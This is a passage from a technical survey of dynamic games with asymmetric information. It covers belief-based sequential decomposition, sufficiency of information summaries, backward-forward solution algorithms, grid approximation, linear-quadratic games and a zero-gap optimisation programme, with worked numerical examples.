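Q_i(b,θ_i,a_i) = Σ_{θ_-i} b_-i(θ_-i) Σ_{a_-i} γ_-i(a_-i|θ_-i) · [ u_i(θ,a) + δ Σ_{θ_i′} K_i(θ_i′|θ_i,a) · V_i(F(b,γ,a),θ_i′) ],

where b_-i is the product of the other players' marginals. Player i's own marginal b_i also belongs in the state, although i knows its type. A weak incumbent knows that it is weak, but its payoff depends on how likely entrants think it is to be tough. As before, the prescription inside F stays the same if player i deviates.

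The equilibrium condition is now V_i(b,θ_i) ≥ Q_i(b,θ_i,a_i) for every belief b, type θ_i and action a_i. Since b varies continuously, there are infinitely many such inequalities, but the number of dimensions no longer grows with the length of the game.

Vasal and colleagues motivate this state with two lemmas. The first, mentioned earlier, is that a player can ignore its past types and use only the public history and its current type. The second replaces the public history with b. For any strategies that use the public history and current types, there are strategies that use b and current types and produce the same probabilities of types and actions in each period.

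In general, the second lemma holds only if players can randomise together. Suppose each player has only one type. In period 1, player 1 tosses a coin to choose between A and B, and in period 2 both players repeat that choice. The public belief never changes, so a strategy based on it can't depend on the first choice. If each player chose A or B separately with equal probability, their actions would differ half the time. To reproduce the original behaviour with belief-based strategies, they would need a public coin toss in period 2.

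### Correlated types

When types are correlated, the marginals are not enough. *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* deals with fixed types that may be correlated in any way. Its method keeps the joint public belief b(θ_i,θ_-i) and derives each player's belief by conditioning on that player's own type:

μ_i(θ_-i|h,θ_i) = b(θ_i,θ_-i) / Σ_{θ′_-i} b(θ_i,θ′_-i).

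In the mining example, suppose again that firm 2 invests with probability 0.9 if its costs are low and 0.3 if they are high. The joint belief changes as follows when it invests:

| Firm 1's costs | Firm 2's costs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Low | High | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| High | Low | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| High | High | 0.40 | 0.20 |

These four numbers determine all the beliefs calculated earlier for this example. For instance, if firm 1 has low costs, it believes that firm 2 has low costs with probability 0.60/0.65 = 0.92. Firm 2's investment also raises the probability an outsider assigns to firm 1 having low costs, from 0.5 to 0.65, because the two plots have similar geology.

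One disadvantage of the joint belief is its size, since it needs a probability for every combination of types. A more serious one appears when a player deviates. Suppose only a low-cost firm 1 is supposed to invest, but a high-cost firm 1 invests anyway. The public belief now gives probability zero to firm 1 having high costs, so the conditioning formula becomes zero divided by zero. Firm 1 has learned nothing about firm 2 and should still believe that firm 2 has low costs with probability 0.2, but the public belief no longer contains that number. This problem does not arise with independent types, because a player never conditions on its own type.

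*An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2023) avoids this problem by keeping a separate public belief for each player. Player i's version is calculated as if i chose all its actions with equal probability, so i's own actions reveal nothing about its type and rule out none of its possible types. In the mining example, firm 1's version stays at 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 after its own investment, and conditioning on high costs gives the correct 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

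We also know less about what these strategies can achieve. *Sequential decomposition* only conjectures that strategies based on the joint belief and a player's own type can produce every payoff that general strategies can. The coin toss example shows that this conjecture, too, requires a public coin, since games where each player has only one type are a special case.

If players keep receiving private signals about a hidden fact, their types change and remain correlated. As described earlier, Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos use each player's private belief about the fact as that player's type. The public part of their state contains, for each possible value v of the fact, a belief about these private beliefs. Given v, the players' private beliefs are independent, so this conditional belief factorises into one part per player even though the joint belief does not.

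With quadratic payoffs and normally distributed signals, each belief reduces to a mean and a covariance, and each player's estimate of another's estimate is a linear function of its own, with coefficients that everybody knows. In standard control problems of this kind, an analyst can compute the covariances in advance. Here the state must include the covariances, because they depend on the equilibrium strategies, and other quantities, because they depend on the actions that players observe.

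### Hidden actions and noisy observations

Types that start out independent can become correlated if players don't see each other's actions. Suppose each of two partners is independently able with probability ½ and otherwise unable. An able partner works and an unable one doesn't, and everyone sees only whether their project succeeds, which it does unless both are unable. After a success, three combinations of types remain, each with probability 1/3. An able partner thinks the other is able with probability ½, but an unable partner is certain that the other is able. The marginal probability that each partner is able is 2/3, so multiplying the marginals would give a probability of 1/9 that both are unable, even though the success rules this out.

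Private histories also grow, because a player remembers its own hidden actions and noisy observations. Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*, compress the private information first and the public information second. A player's private summary S_i must satisfy four conditions:

1. The player can update it from its previous value and new information.
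2. Together with the public information and the current actions, all players' summaries predict their next summaries and the next public observation as well as the full private histories do.
3. It predicts the player's current payoff equally well, given the actions.
4. It gives the player the same beliefs about the other players' summaries.

The second and third conditions concern the future and the present payoff, as in a problem with one decision maker. The fourth is specific to games, where a player must predict what the others will do. The common belief over the hidden state and all players' summaries then replaces the public information.

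The summary that replaces the history may be very short. If one player sees a changing state and the other sees only the actions, the informed player's summary is the current state, and the uninformed player needs no private summary. In another example, each player completely determines its own part of the next state, and there are no public observations. Each player then needs only its last action and latest observation, without a common belief.

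Tavafoghi and colleagues prove that if everyone else uses these summaries, a player has a best response that uses them too. Their method finds perfect Bayesian equilibria, but it assumes that if one player can detect a deviation, all players can detect it at the same time from public information. Without this assumption, a player could detect a deviation alone and have reason to revise its beliefs while the common belief remained unchanged.

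Ouyang and colleagues use their separate public beliefs to obtain a weaker result for hidden actions. They look for Bayes–Nash equilibria, the Nash equilibria of games with private types, which only require each strategy to be optimal at the start. For two players with opposed interests, bounds on the game's value may be easier to find than an equilibrium. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) cites work by Kartik and Nayyar that uses dynamic programming to compute upper and lower values in games with signalling and several kinds of private information.

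### Which equilibria survive

A summary can pass all the tests above and still lose equilibria. Tang and colleagues show this with a game between Alice and Bob. Alice takes 0 or 1 from Bob, who sees what she does. Bob then gives her +1 or −1, which doesn't affect his own payoff. What Alice took doesn't affect second-stage payoffs, so Bob can ignore it without lowering his payoff.

If Bob ignores Alice's action, she takes 1 in every equilibrium and his payoff is −1. But the full game has another equilibrium, in which Bob gives +1 if Alice took 0 and −1 if she took 1. Alice then takes 0 and gets 1, since taking 1 would give her 1 − 1 = 0, and Bob's payoff is 0.

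Simpler strategies can produce the same payoffs. If Alice takes 0 and Bob always gives +1, Alice again gets 1 and Bob gets 0. But this is not an equilibrium, because Alice could take 1 and get 2. Bob's original strategy leads to the same play, and differs only in what Bob does if Alice deviates.

The lemmas of Vasal and colleagues have the same limitation, since they match probabilities only when everyone follows the strategies. The lemmas also construct each player's belief-based strategy from all the players' original strategies. If one player changes its original strategy, everyone's belief-based strategy may change, so a comparison of one player's options in the original game doesn't carry over to the simpler one.

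Tang and colleagues define two properties of summaries that do give guarantees in finite games. A set of summaries is mutually sufficient if each player's summary meets the three conditions at the start of this section whenever the others use strategies based on their own summaries. The game then has at least one Bayes–Nash equilibrium and at least one sequential equilibrium in strategies that use only the summaries. Bob's empty summary is mutually sufficient with Alice's full information. Summaries that combine the common-information belief of Nayyar and colleagues with each player's private information are also mutually sufficient, so their equilibria exist if players may randomise.

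A summary is unilaterally sufficient if it is enough for its owner even when the others use their full information. Let k_i be player i's summary, η_i everything that i has seen and x the current state. The definition requires that

P(x, η_i, η_-i | k_i) = F_i(η_i | k_i) · Φ_i(x, η_-i | k_i),

where F_i does not depend on the others' strategies and Φ_i does not depend on player i's. The information that i discards therefore says nothing more about the state, the others' information or their strategies. If a strategy uses the discarded information, that information works like a private coin toss, and player i can replace it with ordinary randomisation. When every player's summary is unilaterally sufficient, strategies based on the summaries produce exactly the same sets of Bayes–Nash and sequential equilibrium payoffs as general strategies. Bob's empty summary is not unilaterally sufficient,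 because what he discards reveals Alice's strategy.

In games with independent types and public actions, the full public history and a player's current type are together unilaterally sufficient. A player can therefore forget its past types without losing any equilibrium payoffs. This guarantee does not extend to replacing the public history with a strategy-dependent belief. Tang and colleagues give an example in which no equilibrium based on such beliefs exists.

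Even unilateral sufficiency may not preserve all equilibrium payoffs under weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which applies Bayes' rule only on the equilibrium path. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob each have a type of −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability. Bob first chooses between +1, which has no immediate effect, and −1, which adds 0.2 to his payoff and subtracts 1 from Alice's. They then choose simultaneously from −1, 0 and +1. Alice gets 1 if she plays 0 or correctly guesses Bob's type, and Bob loses 1 if he chooses the same number as Alice.

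Alice can deter Bob from choosing −1 at first only if he then expects to lose at least 0.2, so she must play each of the three numbers with probability at least 0.2. But playing 0 always gives her a payoff of 1, so she is willing to play −1 only if she is certain that Bob's type is −1, and +1 only if she is certain that it is +1. No single belief can therefore make her willing to play both −1 and +1, as deterring Bob requires.

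Alice's type doesn't affect payoffs, but weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium lets her beliefs after Bob deviates depend on it. Suppose one type of Alice becomes certain that Bob is −1 and the other that he is +1, and each plays that number with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. Bob then faces −1, 0 and +1 with probability 1/3 each. Deviating yields him 0.2 − 1/3, which is negative, so he doesn't deviate. Alice can't make this threat if her strategy must ignore her type, even though the summary that omits her type is unilaterally sufficient.

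Watson's version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium also allows Alice's two beliefs, because it checks each update separately. Sequential equilibrium excludes them, as does Fudenberg and Tirole's condition that all types of an observer hold the same beliefs about the others. With two players, Battigalli's stricter version coincides with sequential equilibrium, so unilateral sufficiency preserves all payoffs under it. Tang and colleagues conjecture that the same is true for more players.

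### Choosing a summary

The guarantees below are for finite games. "Any solution" means strategies and values that satisfy the inequalities at every value of the summary.

| Features of the game | Summary for player i | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs do not depend on strategies | Public belief and i's private information | A Bayes–Nash and a sequential equilibrium exist in these strategies; some equilibrium payoffs may be lost |
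| Independent types, public actions, and the analyst wants every equilibrium payoff | Full public history and i's current type | Keeps all Bayes–Nash and sequential equilibrium payoffs, but the history still grows |
| Independent types, public actions, and the analyst wants a state of fixed size | One marginal belief per player and i's current type | Any solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium; a solution may not exist, and payoffs may be lost |
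| Correlated fixed types, public actions | Joint public belief and i's type, with a separate belief for each player if deviations could rule out a true type | Any solution is an equilibrium if beliefs after deviations are well defined; a solution may not exist |
| Private signals about a hidden fact, independent given that fact | i's belief about the fact, and the public belief about all players' private beliefs for each value of the fact | Any solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium; a solution may not exist |
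| Hidden actions or noisy observations, and everyone can detect any deviation that one player detects | Sufficient private summary and common belief | Any solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium; existence needs further conditions |
| Hidden actions or noisy observations, without that assumption | Sufficient private summary and one public belief per player | Any solution is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium; a solution may not exist |

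## Solving backward over beliefs

An analyst who knows the public belief at a history can look for the strategies there, but that belief depends on the strategies used earlier. Vasal and colleagues avoid this problem by solving for strategies at every possible belief, working from the last period to the first. They then start from the prior and work forward to find which beliefs arise.

### The two passes

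The backward pass uses the action value over beliefs from the previous section. Write it as Q_i(b,θ_i,a_i; γ) to show that it depends on everybody's prescriptions γ. As before, F(b,γ,a) is the belief that follows b after actions a. In the notation used here, the algorithm of Vasal and colleagues is:

```
BACKWARD PASS
set V_i = 0 after period T, for every player, belief and type
for t = T, T-1, ..., 1:
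    for every public belief b:
        find prescriptions γ such that, for every player i and type θ_i,
            γ_i(.|θ_i) uses only actions a_i that maximise Q_i(b, θ_i, a_i; γ),
            where Q_i contains next period's V_i at the belief F(b, γ, a)
        store Γ_t[b] = γ
        store V_i(b, θ_i) = average of Q_i over the actions in γ_i(.|θ_i)

FORWARD PASS
start with b = prior
for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
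    each player i acts according to Γ_t[b], given its own type
    everyone sees the actions a
    replace b by F(b, Γ_t[b], a)
```

If we remove the entrant's signal from the earlier entry game, b is a single number, the probability that the incumbent is tough. In period 2 the entrant enters if b is below ½ and stays out if b is above ½. At exactly ½ it may stay out with any probability s. The incumbent's value is therefore 0 below ½, 3s at ½ and 3 above.

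In period 1, at the prior of 0.4, a tough incumbent fights. A weak one fights with some probability x and must be indifferent, so next period's value after a fight must be 1. This occurs only at the belief b = ½, and only if the entrant stays out there with probability s = 1/3. As found earlier, Bayes' rule gives this belief when x = 2/3. The forward pass therefore starts at 0.4 with x = 2/3. After a fight, the belief moves to ½ and the entrant stays out with probability 1/3. After accommodation, it moves to 0 and the entrant enters.

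### Why each step is a fixed point

Unlike in an ordinary one-period game with private types, a player's own prescription γ_i appears in its payoff function here, because the other players use it to interpret the player's action. The prescription is thus both the unknown and part of the function being maximised. To separate these roles, Ouyang and colleagues fix a rule for updating beliefs, find an equilibrium of the resulting one-period game, and require the rule to agree with Bayes' rule for that equilibrium.

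F still uses the equilibrium γ_i while player i considers a deviation. Vasal and colleagues point out that player i faces an ordinary decision problem, with the public belief and i's own type as its state, only if γ_i stays fixed in F. Fixing it also lets each type optimise separately.

The entry game shows what goes wrong if an analyst instead lets the belief after a fight change when the weak incumbent deviates to a different x. At x = 0.66, that belief is just above ½ and the entrant stays out for certain, so the analyst calculates the weak incumbent's value as 0.66 × (−1 + 3) = 1.32. This exceeds its equilibrium value of 0, so the analyst rejects the true equilibrium and replaces it with x = 0.66, or something slightly closer to 2/3. But entrants who expect x = 0.66 stay out after every fight, so fighting is worth 2 and a weak incumbent would fight every time. The proposed solution therefore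 violates the equilibrium inequality by 2 − 1.32 = 0.68. The calculation would be right if entrants could observe the probability x itself, but they see only a single action.

### What the theorem covers

Vasal and colleagues prove that if every backward step has a solution, the two passes produce a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The equilibrium strategies depend only on the public belief and the player's current type, but no player can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that depends on the whole public history and all the player's past types. The proof works by induction backward from the last period. At each step, because the update is fixed, a player who deviates today predicts the others' future actions from the same public belief as a player who does not.

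They also prove the converse, that the algorithm can generate every equilibrium in strategies of this form, given the same rule for updating beliefs. To find them all, an analyst has to follow every solution of every step, since different choices at later beliefs lead to different equilibria. The converse requires solutions only at beliefs that some public history produces, and the prescriptions at other beliefs can be arbitrary.

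The structure stays the same when types are correlated but fixed over time. *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* applies the same two passes to the joint belief. It makes no claim about how hard each step is. According to the paper, such a decomposition probably doesn't exist in general if correlated types also change over time, because it would involve an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs.

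### Paying for a public good

The main example in Vasal and colleagues' work is a two-player, two-period game without discounting. In each period, both players receive 1 if at least one of them contributes. Contributing costs a player either 0.2 or 1.2. Each player's cost is private, independent of the other's and the same in both periods, and it is high with prior probability 0.1. Let b_1 and b_2 be the public probabilities that players 1 and 2 have high costs.

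In period 2, a high-cost player never contributes. A low-cost player gets 0.8 from contributing, and from not contributing gets the probability that the other player does. The authors choose the following solution at each belief, though many beliefs have others:

| Beliefs | Low-cost player 1 contributes with probability | Low-cost player 2 contributes with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.2 | 0.8/(1 − b_1) | 0.8/(1 − b_2) |
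| b_1 below 0.2, b_2 above | 1 | 0 |
| b_1 above 0.2, b_2 below | 0 | 1 |
| Both above 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

If others think a player probably has high costs, that player can let someone else pay, so low-cost players have a reason to act as if their costs are high.

One equilibrium has player 1 never contributing in period 1 and player 2 contributing only if its costs are low. Player 2's action reveals its type, and b_2 becomes 0 or 1. Player 1's action reveals nothing, so b_1 stays at 0.1. The action values in period 1 confirm the equilibrium:

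| Player | Contribute | Don't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low cost | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| 1, high cost | −0.2 + 0.72 = 0.52 | 0.9 + 0.72 = 1.62 |
| 2, low cost | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| 2, high cost | −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |

The second number in each sum is the continuation value. If a low-cost player 2 held back, player 1 would take it for a high-cost player and would then pay whenever player 1's own costs were low. This would raise player 2's continuation value from 0.8 to 0.9, but the gain of 0.1 is less than the 0.8 that player 2 would give up today.

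In another equilibrium, which is symmetric, each low-cost player contributes in period 1 with probability 20/27, or about 0.74. The probability would be 8/9 in a one-period game, so low-cost players contribute less when they want to appear high-cost. The paper's formula for the probability that a player who doesn't contribute is high-cost gives about 0.13, but Bayes' rule gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 7/27) = 0.3. The difference matters because the two values lie on opposite sides of the 0.2 threshold. With 0.3, both actions are worth 1.6 to a low-cost player, as the equilibrium requires, whereas with 0.13, not contributing would be worth only about 1.47.

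The paper also solves an infinite-horizon version numerically for discount factors δ of 0, 0.5 and 0.95. As δ rises, low-cost players choose not to contribute at more beliefs. High-cost players never contribute when δ = 0, but at higher δ they begin to contribute at some beliefs where the other player probably has high costs too, because a loss of 0.2 today can help the players take turns. In simulations with δ = 0.95, the players learned each other's types within a few rounds from almost any initial beliefs.

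The payoffs at δ = 0.95 come close to perfect turn-taking. The table gives them per round, next to two benchmarks for a pair of players with the same cost:

| Cost | Equilibrium value, over all beliefs | Perfect coordination | Best independent randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.865 to 0.894 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.395 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

### Sharing a channel

In the game of Ouyang and colleagues, types change and depend on what players do. Two agents share a communication channel for two periods. Each can store one packet, and in each period a new packet arrives at each agent with probability ½. If exactly one agent transmits, the packet gets through and both agents receive 1. If both transmit, the packets collide and remain in storage. An agent whose storage is still full when a packet arrives loses the new packet and incurs a penalty of 2. An agent's type is whether it has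 a packet, and b_i is now the public probability that agent i has one.

In period 2, an agent with a packet wants to transmit if the other transmits with probability below 2/3. The chosen solution has these parts:

- If both beliefs are below 2/3, any agent with a packet transmits.
- If only one belief is at least 2/3, that agent has the channel to itself and the other stays silent.
- If both are at least 2/3, agent i transmits with probability (2/3)/b_i when it has a packet.

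So an agent benefits if the other believes it has a packet to send. With b_2 = 0.5, the value to agent 1 of having a packet jumps from 0 to 1 when b_1 reaches 2/3.

The paper computes the first period numerically. When the prior for each agent is ½, two solutions are easy to check by hand. In one, both agents transmit whenever they have a packet. A silent agent therefore had no packet, and the belief about it after the new arrivals is 0.5. An agent with a packet gets −0.04 from transmitting and −0.5 from staying silent.

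In the other solution, agent 2 transmits whenever it can and agent 1 stays silent even when it has a packet, so agent 1's silence reveals nothing about its storage. New arrivals raise the belief that agent 1 has a packet to 0.75, so it gets the channel in period 2. If agent 1 has a packet, it earns 0.5 by waiting and −0.04 by transmitting. Agent 2 earns 1.25 by transmitting a packet and −1.25 by holding it back. Staying silent can therefore get an agent a turn on the channel, depending on which prescription the other agent thinks it is following.

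### Putting beliefs on a grid

Beliefs are continuous, so unless a formula covers all of them, a computer has to solve each step of the recursion on a finite grid of beliefs. For two players with two types each, a grid spacing of 0.01 gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 points per period. For five players with three types each, even a spacing of 0.1 gives 66 possible beliefs about each player and about 1.25 billion combinations per period. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of periods but exponentially with the number of players.

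Each grid point has its own fixed-point problem. With two players, two types and two actions, there are four unknown probabilities, each of which is 0, 1 or strictly between. Vasal and colleagues suggest going through all 3⁴ = 81 cases. In 16 of them, all four probabilities are 0 or 1, and checking four signs is enough. In another 32, one probability is still unknown, while 24 cases have two unknowns, 8 have three and one has four. With five players, three types each and two actions, there would be 3¹⁵ cases, about 14 million, at each belief.

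The next belief F(b,γ,a) usually falls between grid points, so the program must interpolate value functions that have jumps. In the entry game, suppose the grid has points at 0.49 and 0.51, where the incumbent's values are 0 and 3. Linear interpolation reaches the required value of 1 at a belief of 0.4967, so the program computes that a weak incumbent fights with probability 0.676 instead of 0.667. At that belief the entrant should always enter. If the program also interpolates the entrant's strategy, the entrant stays out with probability 1/3 and loses about 0.002. The result is an approximate equilibrium, and a finer grid makes the loss smaller. If the program rounds beliefs to the nearest grid point instead, the jump remains and the step has no exact solution.

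Bayes' rule causes a second kind of jump. Suppose weak incumbents never fight and tough ones fight with probability 0.001. After a fight, the belief that the incumbent is tough is 1. If the probability falls from 0.001 to 0, Bayes' rule is undefined after a fight and the off-path rule applies instead. In the version of Vasal and colleagues, the belief then stays at the prior of 0.4. An iterative solver can go wrong as it approaches such a corner, so it is safer to test corner cases separately.

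### The infinite horizon

An infinite game has no last period to start from, but prescriptions and values still depend on the belief. The analyst looks for one pair of functions, Γ[b] and V_i(b,θ_i), that satisfies the backward step with the same V on both sides. The earlier contraction argument does not help find this pair, because each new guess for V changes the prescriptions and, through them, the belief updates. Repeating the backward step may therefore never converge, and if it does, a different starting guess may lead to a different solution.

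Checking a candidate solution is easier than finding one. Vasal and colleagues prove that any bounded solution gives a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. They end the game after T periods and give each player a terminal payoff of V_i, evaluated at the final belief and type. The backward pass on this finite game reproduces V_i in every period, so the finite-horizon theorem applies. As T grows, discounting makes the terminal payoff negligible, so no profitable deviation can remain. The map from beliefs to prescriptions is the same in every period, although behaviour changes as beliefs change.

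### When a solution exists

Every finite game with perfect recall has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but its strategies may have to depend on more of the history than the public belief retains. The usual existence proof applies a fixed-point theorem to the players' best responses, which requires payoffs to vary continuously with strategies. Either kind of jump described above can make the proof fail.

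Existence results therefore cover special cases. Vasal and colleagues treat two players with two fixed types and two actions each. Each type's gain from choosing one action over the other is a function of the four unknown probabilities. A solution exists if, wherever this gain jumps, it is either zero at that point or keeps the same sign all around it. This condition is not necessary, and the first period of their public-goods game violates it.

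Ouyang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when a player's private information doesn't affect its own payoff and nobody's actions affect how types develop. In the equilibrium they construct, all types of a player behave alike, so nobody learns anything from actions. For two players with opposed interests, *Sequential decomposition* cites a result that the value function is continuous, which makes the usual existence proof work.

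Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that their general model always has an equilibrium in belief-based strategies. They noted that it would be enough to find one perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which players behave the same way after any two histories with the same public belief. Tang and colleagues report that the conjecture is false, citing a counterexample from earlier work on games among teams.

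A game that can be solved by hand shows how existence can fail. An owner has hidden valuables at a left or a right site, with equal probability. In period 1, the owner visits one site and gets 0.2 for looking after the valuables if they are there. At the same time, a searcher watches one site. If they choose the same site, the searcher gains 0.1 and the owner loses 0.1. Each then knows the other's choice. In period 2, the searcher searches one site. The searcher gets 1 if the valuables are there, and otherwise the owner gets 1.

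Suppose the searcher's choice in period 2 depends only on its belief about where the valuables are. Every possibility contradicts itself:

| Owner's visits in period 1 | Searcher's response | Owner's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| More often to the site with the valuables | Searches the site that the owner visited | Always visit the other site |
| More often to the other site | Searches the site that the owner did not visit | Always visit the site with the valuables |
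| Equally informative either way, with both sites visited | Still believes ½, so searches left with the same probability after either visit | Always visit the site with the valuables |
| Always left, or always right, wherever the valuables are | Watches that site | At least one type of owner switches, whatever the searcher believes after a surprise |

In the last row, being watched lowers the owner's payoff at the expected site by 0.1. The other incentives, from looking after the valuables and from influencing the search, are equal and opposite for the two types, so they can't outweigh the 0.1 for both.

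The game does have an equilibrium if the searcher remembers the visit. The owner visits each site with probability ½ wherever the valuables are, and the searcher watches each with probability ½. The searcher then searches the visited site with probability 0.6. Before the expected loss from being watched, the owner earns 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 from visiting the site with the valuables and also 0.6 from visiting the other site. After either visit, the searcher still believes each site is equally likely to hold the valuables, so it is willing to search with these probabilities. This equilibrium requires the searcher to act differently after two histories that lead to the same belief, which a strategy based on the belief alone can't do.

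Interpolation can hide this failure. With grid points at 0.49 and 0.51, a program can have the owner visit the site that holds the valuables with probability 0.502. The searcher then assigns probability 0.502 to the valuables being at the visited site, and under the interpolated strategy searches there with probability 0.6. The searcher loses only 0.0016 compared with its best choice, and this loss shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing. The program therefore finds a good approximate equilibrium, although the game has no exact equilibrium in these strategies.

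### What to do when a step has no solution

The easiest check is whether any public history produces the belief. If none does, the failure at that belief is harmless by the converse theorem. The analyst has to include histories that follow deviations, and to repeat the check if later changes to the prescriptions alter which beliefs arise.

If the belief does arise, an earlier step may lack a solution because of a choice made at a later step. In the entry game, an entrant with belief ½ may stay out with any probability s, and a program might pick 0 or 1. The first period then has no solution at the prior of 0.4, because only s = 1/3 makes a weak incumbent indifferent. Where a later step has several solutions, the analyst should keep them all, or treat the probability as an unknown and solve for it at the earlier step.

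The off-path rule can also be the problem. When the prior in the entry game is raised to 0.6, suppose both types fight and a surprise leaves beliefs unchanged. The entrant then stays out even after accommodation, so a weak incumbent does better by not fighting. No other prescriptions work under this rule either. But if the entrant takes unexpected accommodation as a sign of weakness, it enters, so both types prefer to fight. Ouyang and colleagues let the analyst choose any off-path rule that excludes types that could not have occurred.

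When neither change helps, the state must include more information. In the game of the hidden valuables, adding the last visit to the public belief is enough. For a short game with independent types, the full public history is a safe choice, as explained earlier. An analyst can instead accept an approximate equilibrium and state the largest gap or, if the game is short, solve for all periods jointly instead of period by period, as the next section describes.

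### Linear-quadratic games

A grid is impractical when the hidden state is a vector of real numbers, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) treats a case where formulas can replace the grid. Two players with opposed interests control a system whose state changes linearly, with normally distributed noise and quadratic costs. Each player sees only its own noisy measurements and not the other's actions.

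Each player keeps an estimate z_i of the state, updates it by a linear formula and takes the action K_i·z_i, where K_i is a matrix to be found for each period. With one decision maker, the analyst could design the estimator first and the control rule afterwards, because a player who knows all the inputs can subtract their effect from its estimation error. Here a player doesn't know the other's input, so the errors depend on both players' control rules. The method alternates between two recursions:

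1. Forward: for given matrices K_1 and K_2, compute how the estimates and their joint covariance develop, and choose the estimators' parameters.
2. Backward: for given estimators, compute the value functions and new matrices K_1 and K_2.

The method repeats these steps until both recursions hold at the same time. The algorithm of Vasal and colleagues needs only one backward pass because it covers every possible belief. This method tracks only the beliefs that the current strategies generate, so it has to recompute them whenever the strategies change. The paper also gives a version for an infinite horizon with average costs.

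However, linear strategies are not optimal in general when the players have different information, and the equilibrium condition covers only deviations to other matrices. A player might therefore gain from a non-linear strategy or from using more of its past measurements. The strongest assumption is that each player takes its own estimate of the state as its best guess of the other's estimate, and reasons no further. This ends the regress of beliefs about beliefs, but it isn't Bayes' rule for two players with different measurements. The paper therefore calls the result an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium and measures the remaining gap in numerical experiments.

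## Solving all the inequalities at once

For a short game, an analyst can treat the strategies, values and beliefs at all histories as the unknowns of one large problem, with the one-shot inequalities as its constraints. A solver then searches for a point at which no player can gain by deviating. This avoids the backward pass over every possible belief.

### The zero-gap programme

Let w_i(h,θ_i) be any positive weights, for instance 1 everywhere. The problem is to minimise

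Z = Σ_{i,h,θ_i} w_i(h,θ_i) · [ V_i(h,θ_i) − Σ_{a_i} π_i(a_i|h,θ_i) · Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) ]

subject to three sets of constraints:

- V_i(h,θ_i) ≥ Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) for every action;
- the probabilities in each π_i are non-negative and sum to one;
- the beliefs μ_i sum to one and follow Bayes' rule.

Q_i stands for the earlier expression in terms of beliefs, the others' strategies and next period's V_i. The V_i are free unknowns, so at most points they aren't the value of any strategy. The expression in square brackets is the gap at one history for one type. Z is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium:

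1. Multiply each inequality V_i ≥ Q_i by π_i and add over the actions. The probabilities sum to one, so V_i ≥ Σ π_i·Q_i. No gap is negative, and neither is Z.
2. Suppose Z = 0. Since the weights are positive, every gap is zero and V_i = Σ π_i·Q_i everywhere. This is the recursion for evaluating a strategy. It has only one solution, so V_i is the true value of π_i.
3. The constraints V_i ≥ Q_i now mean that no one-shot deviation gains. By the one-shot deviation principle, no other deviation gains either.
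4. Conversely, any equilibrium and its values satisfy the constraints and make every gap zero.

A finite game always has an equilibrium of this kind, so we know in advance that the minimum is zero. In practice, a solver stops at some small positive Z. If the game is finite and all the weights are 1, no player can then gain more than Z by deviating at any history. This is because V_i is at least the best-response value and exceeds the value of π_i by the expected discounted sum of the later gaps, which is at most Z.

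The weights must be positive even at histories that π never reaches. An analyst who weights each history by its probability under π may get Nash equilibria that aren't perfect Bayesian. The probabilities must also sum to one. As Zhang and Zhu point out, this constraint rules out the trivial solution in which every probability is zero, which would make every Q_i and Z zero too.

Zhang and Zhu's version extends a programme for stochastic games from Filar and Vrieze's textbook *Competitive Markov Decision Processes* (1997). In those games all players see the state, so the values depend only on the state and the problem contains no beliefs.

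Since the probabilities sum to one, each gap equals Σ π_i·(V_i − Q_i), a sum of products of non-negative numbers. Z is zero only if every product is. This gives an equivalent form without an objective:

0 ≤ π_i(a_i|h,θ_i) ⊥ V_i(h,θ_i) − Q_i(h,θ_i,a_i) ≥ 0,

where ⊥ means that at least one of the two sides is zero. Mathematicians call this a complementarity problem. If the analyst guesses which side is zero for each action, only equations remain, and that is how we solved the entry game by hand. With two actions there are three possible guesses at each decision point (only the first action, only the second, or both). The entry game has six decision points and so 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The five-period game with two types and two actions has 1,364 decision points for the two players together, and the number of combinations has 651 digits.

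### Why a solver can fail

Z contains products of a player's own probabilities, its beliefs, the other players' probabilities and next period's values, so the problem is not convex. A solver that only takes steps that decrease Z may stop at a local minimum where Z is positive.

This can happen even in a one-period game where each player has a single type. Suppose two firms decide whether to adopt a new standard. Firm 1 gets 1 from adopting alone, 4 if both adopt and 0 if it doesn't adopt. Firm 2 gets −2 from adopting alone, 2 if both adopt and 0 if it doesn't adopt. Firm 1 always does better by adopting, so the only equilibrium is that both adopt. If firm 1 adopts with probability 0.5 and firm 2 never adopts, firm 2 is indifferent and firm 1 loses 0.5 by adopting only half the time, so Z = 0.5. If firm 1's probability changes to 0.4 or 0.6, Z rises to 0.6 or 0.8. If firm 2's probability rises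 to 0.1, Z rises to 0.65. Every small change from this point raises Z, even though the point is not an equilibrium.

The analyst can restart the solver from many different points, or use a global solver, which divides the region into pieces and discards those that can't contain the minimum. A global solver doesn't get stuck at a local minimum, but its running time may grow exponentially with the number of unknowns.

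Off-path beliefs cause a different problem. To avoid dividing by zero, the programme states Bayes' rule as a product:

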